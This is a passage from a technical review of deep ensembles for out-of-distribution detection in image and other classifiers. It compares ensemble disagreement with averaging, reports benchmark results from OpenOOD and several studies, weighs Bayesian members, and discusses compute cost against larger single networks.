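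If disagreement explains so little, something else must explain why deep ensembles do better than single networks. Xia and Bouganis propose that different members make different mistakes as detectors, so averaging cancels some of the mistakes, just as it does when an ensemble classifies familiar images.

A small constructed example shows how this works. Two networks give these confidences to two ID images and one OOD image:

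| | ID image A | ID image B | OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each network ranks only one of the two ID images above the OOD image, so its AUROC is 50%. The average ranks both above the OOD image, so its AUROC is 100%. The networks' confidences differ only on the ID images, so the improvement does not come from disagreement about the OOD image.

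Xia and Bouganis support this with an inequality. Suppose one converts each member's score into a probability Pₘ for the correct answer, "ID" or "OOD". Then

−log((1/M) Σₘ Pₘ) ≤ −(1/M) Σₘ log Pₘ

The left side is the loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average loss of the members. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer, these losses are 0.36 and 0.40. The inequality guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member by this measure, but not that it beats the best member. It does not apply to AUROC or FPR95.

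The results for average member entropy are stronger evidence. This score averages the members' separate uncertainties, so it doesn't measure their disagreement on the input. It still lowered the mean FPR95 from 62.1% for one network to 57.5%, slightly more than total entropy did. The ensemble could therefore get nearly all of its advantage without measuring disagreement.

Some of the gain also comes from better classification, as Vaze and colleagues' results suggested. The ensemble's error was 16.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% for its members. Based on Krumpl and colleagues' values for MSP, this 2.7-point increase in accuracy would add only about 0.6 points of AUROC, but the ensemble's MSP gained 2.2 points. The estimate is rough because those values come from other networks, but it suggests that higher accuracy is not the main reason for the gain.

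If an ensemble is an average of detectors, better detectors should make a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis therefore calculated the energy score for each of the five members and averaged the scores. This gave the lowest mean FPR95 in their comparison, 43.4%.

Most of this improvement came from the choice of score. Replacing entropy with energy on a single network lowered the mean FPR95 by 14.4 points, and averaging the energy over five networks lowered it by another 4.3. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones, however, the ensemble's total entropy did better than its average energy, with an AUROC of 79.7% against 77.6%.

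The study uses only one ensemble, one architecture and one ID dataset, so we can't tell how much the ensemble results would vary if the training were repeated. The gap for mutual information is too large for this to matter much, but the half-point difference between total entropy and average member entropy could easily be due to chance.

### Equally accurate networks can be very different detectors

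The averaging account depends on members making different detection errors. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much separately trained networks differ. They describe the differences using the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Each trained network lies in its own low region of this landscape. The networks in their plots all had a low loss on ID data but very different losses on OOD data.

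The plots are mainly an illustration, because an OOD image has no correct label among the known classes. The detection scores are more direct evidence. Five DenseNet-121 networks trained on ImageNet-1K had accuracies between 74.3% and 74.5%, but their FPR95 varied more with iNaturalist as the OOD data. It ranged from 55.7% to 61.0% for MSP, from 52.9% to 60.9% for energy, and from 46.6% to 84.7% for RankFeat, which removes the strongest single component from an image's features before computing the energy.

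These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. RankFeat had a lower FPR95 than energy on one of the five networks (46.6% versus 60.9%) but a higher one on another (84.7% versus 53.3%).

Fang and colleagues then combined the networks. They averaged the members' logits or features and ran the detector on the result, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues averaged the softmax probabilities. For ResNet-50 with MSP on iNaturalist, FPR95 fell from an average of 56.9% for one network to 53.1% for two, 52.2% for three and 51.8% for four. The gains for other detectors varied widely:

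| FPR95 (%), ResNet-50 | iNaturalist, one network | iNaturalist, four networks | Textures, one network | Textures, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.9 | 51.8 | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| ODIN | 54.1 | 47.7 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| Energy | 57.1 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 46.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.7 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| RankFeat | 87.9 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 35.1 |

Averaging improved all three scores based on the classifier's outputs by about 4 to 8 points. RankFeat, whose results differed most between networks, also improved the most. The Mahalanobis detector did not improve on either dataset.

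Averaging features across networks may be unreliable because separately trained networks do not encode features in the same way. A unit that responds to fur in one network may respond to wheels in another, so their average has no clear meaning. In one test with CIFAR-10 and scene images, averaging features from eight ResNet-18 networks worsened the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 from 40.1% to 57.4%. With a wider network, however, the same procedure improved it from 20.2% to 13.7%.

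Fang and colleagues also found that adding separately trained members improved detection more than adding copies of one trained network with small random changes to their weights. This supports the idea that an ensemble gains more when its members make different errors.

An ensemble can do worse than its best member. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the four-member DenseNet ensembles with RankFeat had an average FPR95 of 38.7%, while the best single network did better, at 34.7%. But single networks averaged 54.9%, and no one can know in advance which one will do best on unseen data.

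Fang and colleagues also report that results varied less between ensembles than between single networks. For MSP on ResNet-50, the standard deviation fell from 1.8 points to 0.6. This drop overstates how stable ensembles are, because they drew every four-member ensemble from the same five networks. Any two different ensembles therefore shared three members.

Their mathematical argument adds little. It assumes linear classifiers whose weights all point in nearly the same direction, which leaves out the differences between members that the experiments depend on. It also concerns how accuracy changes on shifted data from known classes, not the detection of unknown classes.

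### When does disagreement help?

Later studies give mutual information some support, but most of them compare it with different alternatives. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found it the best of three measures of epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. The other two come from the same kind of split as above, but each replaces the logarithm with another loss.

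With the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, the total uncertainty is 1 minus the ensemble's top probability. MSP can therefore be split as well:

1 − maxₖ p̄ₖ = average of (1 − maxₖ pₘₖ) + average of (maxₖ pₘₖ − pₘⱼ)

Here j is the ensemble's top class. The right-hand term is zero whenever all members assign the highest probability to the same class, even if one gives it 0.9 and another 0.6. Mutual information is about 0.09 bits in that case, which may be why it worked better. But finding the best measure of disagreement does not show whether disagreement works better than total entropy or energy, which is what Xia and Bouganis asked.

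*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does include such a comparison, and disagreement performed better. A five-member ensemble trained on hospital records from intensive care was tested on detecting records of newborns. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for MSP. These results come from only one ensemble, so chance may account for some of the 5-point gap. The records contain 44 measurements per patient, not images, and ambiguous familiar cases may be more common in them than among ImageNet photographs.

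In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 3.2 times as much mutual information on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. The paper concludes that mutual information is the more informative score for OOD detection. The ratio confirms that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but a ratio of averages does not show how well a threshold separates individual images. In the hospital test, for example, the variance between members had a higher OOD-to-ID ratio than mutual information (2.7 against 2.3) but a slightly lower AUROC.

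In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) report a large benchmark that scored ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by their epistemic uncertainty. The deep ensemble clearly beat a single network on Textures and iNaturalist. A single network has no other members to disagree with, so its score must measure something other than disagreement. The result therefore shows that the ensemble beat the baseline, but it doesn't show that disagreement was the ensemble's best score, so it doesn't contradict Xia and Bouganis.

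How disagreement is measured also matters. Raina studied Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, drawing 500 sets of weights from each. Mutual information often did worse than measures of how much the top class's logit varied across the 500 versions. The logit measures did about as well as total entropy. Scores that use only probabilities may miss some of the disagreement, because the softmax limits how far probabilities, unlike logits, can differ. However, these networks were not deep ensembles, and samples from one Bayesian network may differ less than separately trained networks.

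Other researchers train members to disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does this at ImageNet scale, using difficult training images, so it needs no separate OOD data. Its score for the diversity of predictions improved detection on iNaturalist, OpenImages and corrupted ImageNet images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to satellite images, with several output layers on one shared network. For one architecture, training these layers to disagree on inputs unlike the training data raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 points on four OOD datasets. Disagreement is a weak signal in standard ensembles, but they aren't trained to make it a good one, so ensembles that are may not have the same weakness.

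Relying on disagreement is also open to a theoretical objection, raised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). As a Bayesian model's training data grow, the range of plausible weights narrows until the model has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. Unfamiliar inputs still exist at that point, even though low epistemic uncertainty would imply that there are none.

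Deep ensembles may not follow this pattern exactly, because different random starts can lead to different networks even with a lot of data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also questions whether the variation between members of large networks matches the usual statistical meanings of uncertainty. But Fang and colleagues found that detection differed less between networks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that ImageNet's much larger training set may be the reason. If so, disagreement would be most useful where training data are scarce.

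### The score has to be the same on both sides

The choice of score can decide whether an ensemble appears to beat a single network. In Xia and Bouganis's results, one network with the energy score had a mean FPR95 of 47.7%, better than the 58.0% of five networks with total entropy. Someone who compared only these two would conclude that the ensemble was a waste of computing power. When both use the energy score, the ensemble does better, with 43.4% against the single network's 47.7%.

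No single score is best for every ensemble. Energy was far better than MSP on iNaturalist in Xia and Bouganis's 200-class test, but in Fang and colleagues' 1,000-class test the two tied at 51.8% for four ResNet-50 networks. On Textures, energy was again better, with 46.1% against MSP's 63.7% (lower is better). Single networks also tied on iNaturalist, so combining them did not cause the tie.

The order of averaging and calculating the energy can matter too. Xia and Bouganis calculated each member's energy and then averaged, while Fang and colleagues averaged the logits and then calculated the energy. Suppose two members give logits of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each has a negative energy of 4.02, so the average is 4.02, just as it would be if both members gave (4, 0). Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2), which has a negative energy of only 2.69. Averaging the logits first therefore lowers the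 confidence when members disagree, so it includes some of the information that average energy leaves out.

Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' logits before computing a score. They compared this with ZODE, which scores each network separately and then combines p-values, which express how unusual each score is among ID images. With energy and four DenseNet networks, averaging the logits first had a mean FPR95 of 50.6%, against 56.8% for ZODE, but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.0% and 88.7%. With MSP, averaging first had the better FPR95 and ZODE the better AUROC. ZODE does not simply average the scores, so this comparison does not show which of the two energy calculations is better. A paper that reports "a deep ensemble with energy" therefore needs to state what it averaged and at which step.

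## How have deep ensembles done in large comparisons?

The ensemble studies so far mostly compare an ensemble with single copies of the same network. Larger comparisons add Bayesian networks, other post-hoc detectors and methods that change the training. Some measure how trustworthy a classifier's probabilities remain when known classes change in appearance, while others measure how well a score separates new classes from known ones. Deep ensembles lead more clearly in the tests of probabilities than in the tests of new classes.

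### Probabilities under covariate shift

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how accuracy and calibration change when the test data shift away from the training data. They knew of no earlier rigorous, large-scale comparison of this kind. According to the summary by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, deep ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference, which trains a Bayesian neural network by fitting a simple distribution over its weights, did worst.

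*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) uses the same protocol to compare four methods on CIFAR-10: a single ResNet-18, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a cheaper kind of ensemble. Over five random seeds, the deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration, and it was also the best at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 92.4%. On ordinary test images, its accuracy was 95.2% and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.7 points. On the most heavily corrupted images, its accuracy fell to 57.5% and the gap grew to 20.6 points, so even the best of the four methods was badly calibrated there.

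Seligmann and colleagues tested newer Bayesian methods on more realistic data. They used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Two of the tasks are classifying 182 animal species in photographs from new camera locations and classifying buildings and land use in satellite images from different years. The other four are estimating wealth from satellite images, identifying the treatment given to cells, flagging toxic comments, and predicting star ratings from product reviews.

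With convolutional image classifiers, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks, Bayesian or not. This was true even when all members started from the same pre-trained network and differed at first only in their last layer. On the wealth task, all methods had similar accuracy, with no significant differences.

Ensembles brought no benefit on the two text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members, all fine-tuned from one pre-trained language model, converged to the same solution. But ensembling did help the image classifiers, which also started from shared weights and trained for a similar number of steps. The type of network or the task may therefore matter more than the training procedure. Both text tasks used the same small transformer, DistilBERT, so other language models may behave differently.

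The study also reports a signed calibration error, which equals accuracy minus average confidence. A classifier that is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 80% scores +10 points, which means it is underconfident. Ensembling almost always lowered confidence, which corrected overconfident classifiers but tended to make well-calibrated ones underconfident.

Better calibration does not guarantee better detection. Multiplying every confidence by 0.9 could greatly improve the calibration of an overconfident classifier, but it would not change the ranking of images by confidence, so the AUROC would stay the same. An ensemble becomes a better detector only if averaging improves that ranking. The WILDS tests described here did not measure this, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

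### The first OpenOOD benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested deep ensembles on new classes in the first version of OpenOOD. Their paper does not state how many members the ensemble had. These are its results next to those of five single-network methods:

| AUROC (%) | Open-set average | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.9 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
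| Temperature scaling | 84.5 | 87.9 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| ViM | 81.1 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.5 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| PixMix | 84.1 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 |

The ensemble had the best average across the four open-set tests, although it did not come first on any of them. The energy score beat it on handwritten digits (98.1% against 97.2%), PixMix on CIFAR-10 (90.9% against 87.8%), and nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 (83.4% against 83.1%). On TinyImageNet, a method that blends training images beat it by 0.2 points. Each of these four methods was about 2 to 7 points behind the ensemble on at least one other test, so the ensemble had the best average because it did consistently well.

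Results for near-OOD detection were similar. The ensemble averaged 89.8% across three ID datasets (digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), against 89.0% for nearest neighbours and 88.8% for PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterns such as fractals. Its best result was on CIFAR-100, where it beat MSP by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 it scored lower than both PixMix and UDG. UDG, which trains with extra images, scored 91.9%.

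The ensemble did worse on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it scored lower than nearest neighbours, ViM, PixMix and even temperature scaling, which only divides the logits of one network by a constant. G-ODIN, a training method that separately estimates how familiar an input is, reached 86.0%, 5.3 points more than the ensemble.

Some of the gaps are too small to interpret, because each method was run only once. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, nearest neighbours and the ensemble were 0.1 points apart. Zhang and colleagues later found a standard deviation of 0.25 points between training runs for MSP on this test, so another run could easily reverse the order. The ensemble's 3.7-point lead over MSP is much less likely to be due to chance.

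Single networks have also improved since 2022. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5, logit normalisation and outlier exposure both scored above 92%. The ensemble's 90.6% comes from the older version of OpenOOD. This test changed little between versions, so an ensemble of ordinary networks would probably still score lower than both methods.

Yang and colleagues did not run the ensemble on ImageNet, because they lacked the computing power to train new networks on it. Their benchmark therefore does not show whether the ensemble is as consistent on large images as on small ones.

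### Counting errors and unknown classes together

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) compares a five-member deep ensemble, scored by MSP, with ten other methods. It treats misclassifying a known class and classifying an image of an unknown class as equal failures, because both mislead a user who relies on the classifier's answer.

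Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, one sorts the test images by confidence and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. At each step, the risk is the share of accepted images that are either misclassified or OOD. AURC is the average risk over all steps, so lower is better. For example, if four images, from most to least confident, are correct, correct, OOD and misclassified, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. If the OOD image came first instead, the risks would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.58.

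For the smaller test, Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five related classes. They trained on two classes from each group and used the other three as near-OOD data. A classifier trained on orchids and roses, for example, could be tested on tulips. The far-OOD data were house numbers, textures, random noise and a corrected version of the LSUN scenes. For methods that needed OOD images for training or tuning, they used TinyImageNet with the overlapping classes removed.

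| CIFAR test | Accuracy (%) | AURC | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | House numbers | Scenes | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.4 | 0.773 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| ODIN | 74.4 | 0.802 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| ReAct | 74.4 | 0.802 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| OpenMax | 74.0 | 0.769 | 64.2 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 0.740 | 71.1 | 96.1 | 86.9 | 97.7 | 80.9 |
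| Deep ensemble | 79.5 | 0.732 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.6 | 77.5 | 95.0 |

The ensemble had the best AURC, while ODIN and ReAct did worse than plain MSP. ReAct's result is uncertain because its AURC varied between runs by more than its gap to MSP. It is clearer that ODIN did worse than MSP. According to Kim and colleagues, ODIN changes the softmax outputs, which makes OOD images easier to detect but misclassified images harder to detect.

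Outlier exposure was much better than the ensemble on house numbers, scenes and textures. Its average AUROC over the five OOD sets was 86.6%, against 80.4% for the ensemble. Kim and colleagues attribute the ensemble's better AURC to its accuracy, which was 6.6 points higher.

One can check this explanation by calculating the best AURC that each classifier could reach. If a share c of all test images are ID images that the classifier labels correctly, a perfect ranking accepts these first and gives an AURC of

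1 − c + c · ln c

Pooling the CIFAR test's 4,000 ID images and 29,640 OOD images gives a c of 9.4% for the ensemble and 8.7% for outlier exposure, so their best possible AURCs are 0.683 and 0.701. The ensemble's AURC was 0.049 above its best possible value, and outlier exposure's was 0.038 above. Outlier exposure therefore came closer to a perfect ranking, but the ensemble had the lower AURC because it classified more ID images correctly. This is a real advantage for a user who needs correct answers, but it is not evidence that ensembles detect OOD inputs better.

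A single network scored by MSP had an AURC 0.076 above its best possible value of 0.697. The ensemble had a lower AURC. About a third of the improvement came from a lower best possible AURC, and the rest came from better ranking.

### The same test with ImageNet photographs

For their larger test, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. The near-OOD data were 200 other ImageNet classes close to the training classes in WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet. The far-OOD data came from collections of food, objects and scenes, with classes related to ImageNet removed.

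| ImageNet test | Accuracy (%) | AURC | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Food | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.1 | 0.586 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| ODIN | 81.1 | 0.590 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| ReAct | 81.1 | 0.618 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| OpenMax | 81.3 | 0.621 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 83.2 | 0.576 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.3 | 0.570 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 84.9 |

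The ensemble again had the best AURC and accuracy, but not the highest AUROC on any of the four OOD sets. Outlier exposure was slightly ahead on near-OOD classes and food, OpenMax on objects, and ReAct on scenes. The ensemble still had the highest average AUROC, 82.9%, because OpenMax and ReAct did very badly on food. Outlier exposure was second, with 82.6%.

By the same calculation, about three quarters of the ensemble's AURC gain over MSP came from its higher accuracy. Better ranking mattered less here than on CIFAR. On food, the ensemble had the same AUROC as a single network.

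Kim and colleagues averaged the other methods' scores over five runs, but they built only one ensemble for each test, from the five baseline networks. We therefore do not know how much the scores would vary between ensembles, so we should be cautious about small gaps. The ensemble scored 0.1 points below outlier exposure on near-OOD classes, which is effectively a tie.

The comparison also lacks feature-based detectors. Kim and colleagues dropped the Mahalanobis detector after it scored 51.8% on the corrected LSUN scenes. Earlier work had reported 98.2% for CIFAR-100 against the flawed version. The detector seemed to depend on resizing artefacts, but without it the benchmark has no method that measures distances in feature space. The benchmark also omits nearest neighbours, the ensemble's closest competitor in OpenOOD's open-set tests.

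Kim and colleagues also tried the variance between the members' predictions as a score. It did worse than both MSP and the entropy of the average prediction, which did about as well as each other. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that disagreement is a weak score for ordinary ensembles.

### Detecting corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every method started from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs, with five random seeds. The OOD images were ImageNet photographs corrupted at the second of five strengths. A good detector in this test flags a blurry photograph of a dog as OOD, which OpenOOD's full-spectrum test would count as a mistake.

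The Mahalanobis detector did best, but it was the only method trained on corrupted images of the same strength as the test images, and its lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues tested it at the third strength. Among the methods that produce several predictions per image, a shallow ensemble, which has several output layers on one shared network, came first, ahead of the deep ensemble. If the deep ensemble's members all started from the same pre-trained weights, they may have been more alike than members with separate random starts, which could have reduced the ensemble's advantage.

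For each method that produces several predictions, the study considered 14 ways of turning them into one score and reported the best. The best score often did not measure disagreement among the predictions. When the shallow ensemble used mutual information instead of its best score, its AUROC fell to about that of a single ordinary network.

Mutual information and the average entropy of the members ranked ImageNet images similarly, which helps explain this. Their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method with several predictions, including the deep ensemble. If they measured different kinds of uncertainty, they should often rank images differently.

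Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so a network has learned less about them. Using a related way of splitting the uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest appears to come from the measures themselves. A user who switches from average entropy to mutual information gets much the same ranking of images.

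The study also tested how well the scores separate correct from wrong predictions on ordinary ImageNet images. Most methods came within 1.4 AUROC points of a single network. Newer methods such as HET-XL, which predicts how noisy each input is, did no better than deep ensembles or dropout.

The most important result for judging older evidence is that the ranking of methods often changes with the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on 13 tasks, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet. On nine of the tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.5 or lower. A deep ensemble's rank on small images is therefore a poor guide to its rank on large ones.

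### Do Bayesian members make a better ensemble?

Deep ensembles do not approximate Bayesian neural networks especially well, although researchers often interpret them as rough approximations in which each member represents one plausible setting of the weights. When Seligmann and colleagues compared several methods with a very compute-intensive reference calculation on CIFAR-10, single networks with dropout or SWAG came closer to the reference than the deep ensemble did. SWAG continues training a finished network, records its weights after each epoch and fits a Gaussian distribution to them.

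This suggests combining the two ideas. An ensemble finds several good settings of the weights, and a Bayesian method could add the plausible settings around each one. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this helps. They trained each type of network 30 times and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. For each size they drew 30 different combinations to measure how much the results varied.

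They then replaced each trained member with a distribution around its weights. Besides SWAG, they used a last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to only the final layer's weights, and a more flexible version of that approximation. The tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, judging the sentiment of sentences, and predicting a property of molecules.

Their main measure on ID data was the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The table shows it for CIFAR-100, where values closer to zero are better:

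| Members | Ordinary members | SWAG members | Laplace members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | −0.792 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |

Bayesian treatment clearly helped a single network, but with five or more members, ordinary ensembles gave slightly better probabilities than ensembles of Bayesian networks. With 20 members, the typical probability of the correct class was 47.0% for the ordinary ensemble and 46.2% for the Bayesian one, which used SWAG. Accuracy was almost equal, at 79.2% and 79.4%.

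The order was different on OOD data, where ensembles with Bayesian members had a higher AUROC than deep ensembles at every size, though the lead was very small with 10 or 20 members. The best Bayesian method depended on the dataset and the network. For OOD data, Jordahn and colleagues used house numbers and the other CIFAR dataset for the image classifiers, financial news for the sentiment classifier, and a different collection of molecules for the last task.

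Part of the gain may come from finding better weights rather than from the Bayesian treatment. SWAG also averages the recorded weights, and this average can be used as an ordinary network. On the molecules, an ensemble of these averaged networks detected OOD data better than the full SWAG ensemble, which adds a distribution around each average.

Jordahn and colleagues also reduced the spread of the Bayesian distributions in large CIFAR ensembles. In nearly every case, a narrower distribution gave better probabilities on ID data. They suggest that the members would need joint tuning, because an ensemble of individually calibrated members can be underconfident. For users who can run ten or more members, they recommend ordinary deep ensembles, which are simpler and need no further tuning. Bayesian members make more sense when memory limits the ensemble to very few networks.

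Bayesian methods may have a larger advantage when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on only 5,000 handwritten digits and tested on small pictures of clothing. With entropy as the score, AUROC was 79.3% for an ordinary network and 94.2% for a Bayesian one that averaged 500 sets of weights. The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-10 classifiers that started from ImageNet weights. On house numbers, for example, AUROC rose from 90.8% to 91.1%. Raina and Schmah compared Bayesian networks only with single networks, so it is unclear whether an ensemble of five ordinary networks would match the Bayesian one on the digits.

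### Most of the rivals are old

The post-hoc detectors in the first OpenOOD benchmark and in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2022 or earlier. Neither study includes SCALE, which came first in Long and colleagues' comparison and had the best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison. The later Bayesian studies include newer methods, but they compare ensembles mainly with other ways of estimating uncertainty.

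Papers on new detectors, for their part, often compare them only with other detectors on single networks. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is an example. Despite the name, its method combines several detection methods rather than several separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, averaged over six OOD datasets, it reports these results:

| CIFAR-10 | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
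|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.2 | 47.1 |
| SCALE | 93.9 | 28.6 |
| fDBD | 96.1 | 20.5 |
| ViM | 96.6 | 16.5 |
| Combined methods | 96.9 | 15.6 |

The comparison does not include a deep ensemble, but in it, replacing MSP with ViM on one network lowered FPR95 by more than 30 points. In Fang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, averaging four networks lowered the FPR95 of MSP by only about 4 to 5 points. The datasets and networks differ, so these figures can't be compared exactly, but an ensemble scored by MSP seems unlikely to match the best single-network detectors on such data.

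However, a newer score can often be used together with an ensemble. PixMix, logit normalisation and outlier exposure change how a network trains, so they could also be used for every member. OpenOOD and Kim and colleagues list these training methods and deep ensembles as alternatives, so their rankings do not show how much an ensemble would add to the strongest single network. How much it adds may also depend on the detector, as it did in Fang and colleagues' tests.

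There is even less evidence on large photographs. Of the comparisons above that rank deep ensembles on new classes, only Kim and colleagues' uses full-size ImageNet photographs, and it covers 200 classes and one ensemble. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues includes deep ensembles trained on all of ImageNet, and they also outperform a single network at that scale. Testing whether an ensemble would still improve on ViM or SCALE on all of ImageNet requires a comparison in which every member uses the same detector as the single network.

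## Can a single model match a deep ensemble at the same cost?

In most of the comparisons so far, the deep ensemble used several times as much computation as the single networks. Part of its lead may come from this extra computation, which could instead go toward a larger network. When known classes change in appearance, a larger network seems to do as well as an ensemble of equal accuracy. The evidence below is inconclusive on whether this also holds for detecting new classes.

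### What an ensemble costs

The computation and memory an ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members. Each member needs its own computation during training and prediction, and its own copy of the weights (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024). Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

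Measured prediction time can grow more slowly than the number of networks. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) compared a method that uses ten ResNet-18 networks with one that uses a single network. The ten-network method took ten times as long to train (21,363 seconds against 2,136) but only 7.6 times as long to predict. In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) timed VGG-16 networks on batches of 64 small images. A five-member ensemble took 34.9 milliseconds per batch, 2.8 times as long as the 12.5 milliseconds a single-network method took.

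Some published timings exaggerate the difference. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues recorded 15,380 seconds for the deep ensemble and 77 for MSP, a ratio of about 200. But the 77 seconds exclude the time spent training the classifier that MSP uses. If the ensemble had five members, each took about 3,080 seconds, so training one classifier and running MSP on it would take about a fifth as long as the ensemble.

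The relevant compute ratio depends on whether the user already has a trained classifier. If so, maximum softmax probability (MSP) adds almost no compute, while a five-member ensemble requires training four more networks. A user without one has to train at least one network for either method. A larger single network also has to be trained from scratch, so a fair comparison between it and an ensemble includes the training compute of both.

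### A larger network with the same accuracy

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a larger single network that classifies equally well. All their OOD images show known classes, so the study is about covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-10.1 (a newer collection of photographs), ImageNet images of the same ten classes, and corrupted images. For ImageNet, they used ImageNet-V2 and corrupted images.

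They began with disagreement, using ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They split each ensemble's uncertainty much as entropy splits into average member entropy and mutual information, but with squares instead of logarithms:

1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ² = average of (1 − Σₖ pₘₖ²) + variance

Here the variance measures how much the members' probabilities differ, summed over the classes. It was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance for the two groups usually differed by only a few per cent, except on some heavily corrupted images. Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern for mutual information on new classes.

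The formula alone does not imply this result. Abe and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference, to a small artificial dataset. Its variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs even after the same adjustment. They therefore warn against treating ensemble members as true samples from a Bayesian model.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. When an ensemble classifies an image, its Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the first class is correct. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble averages their predictions to (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.50. This is lower than the members' average score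 by 0.32, which equals the variance.

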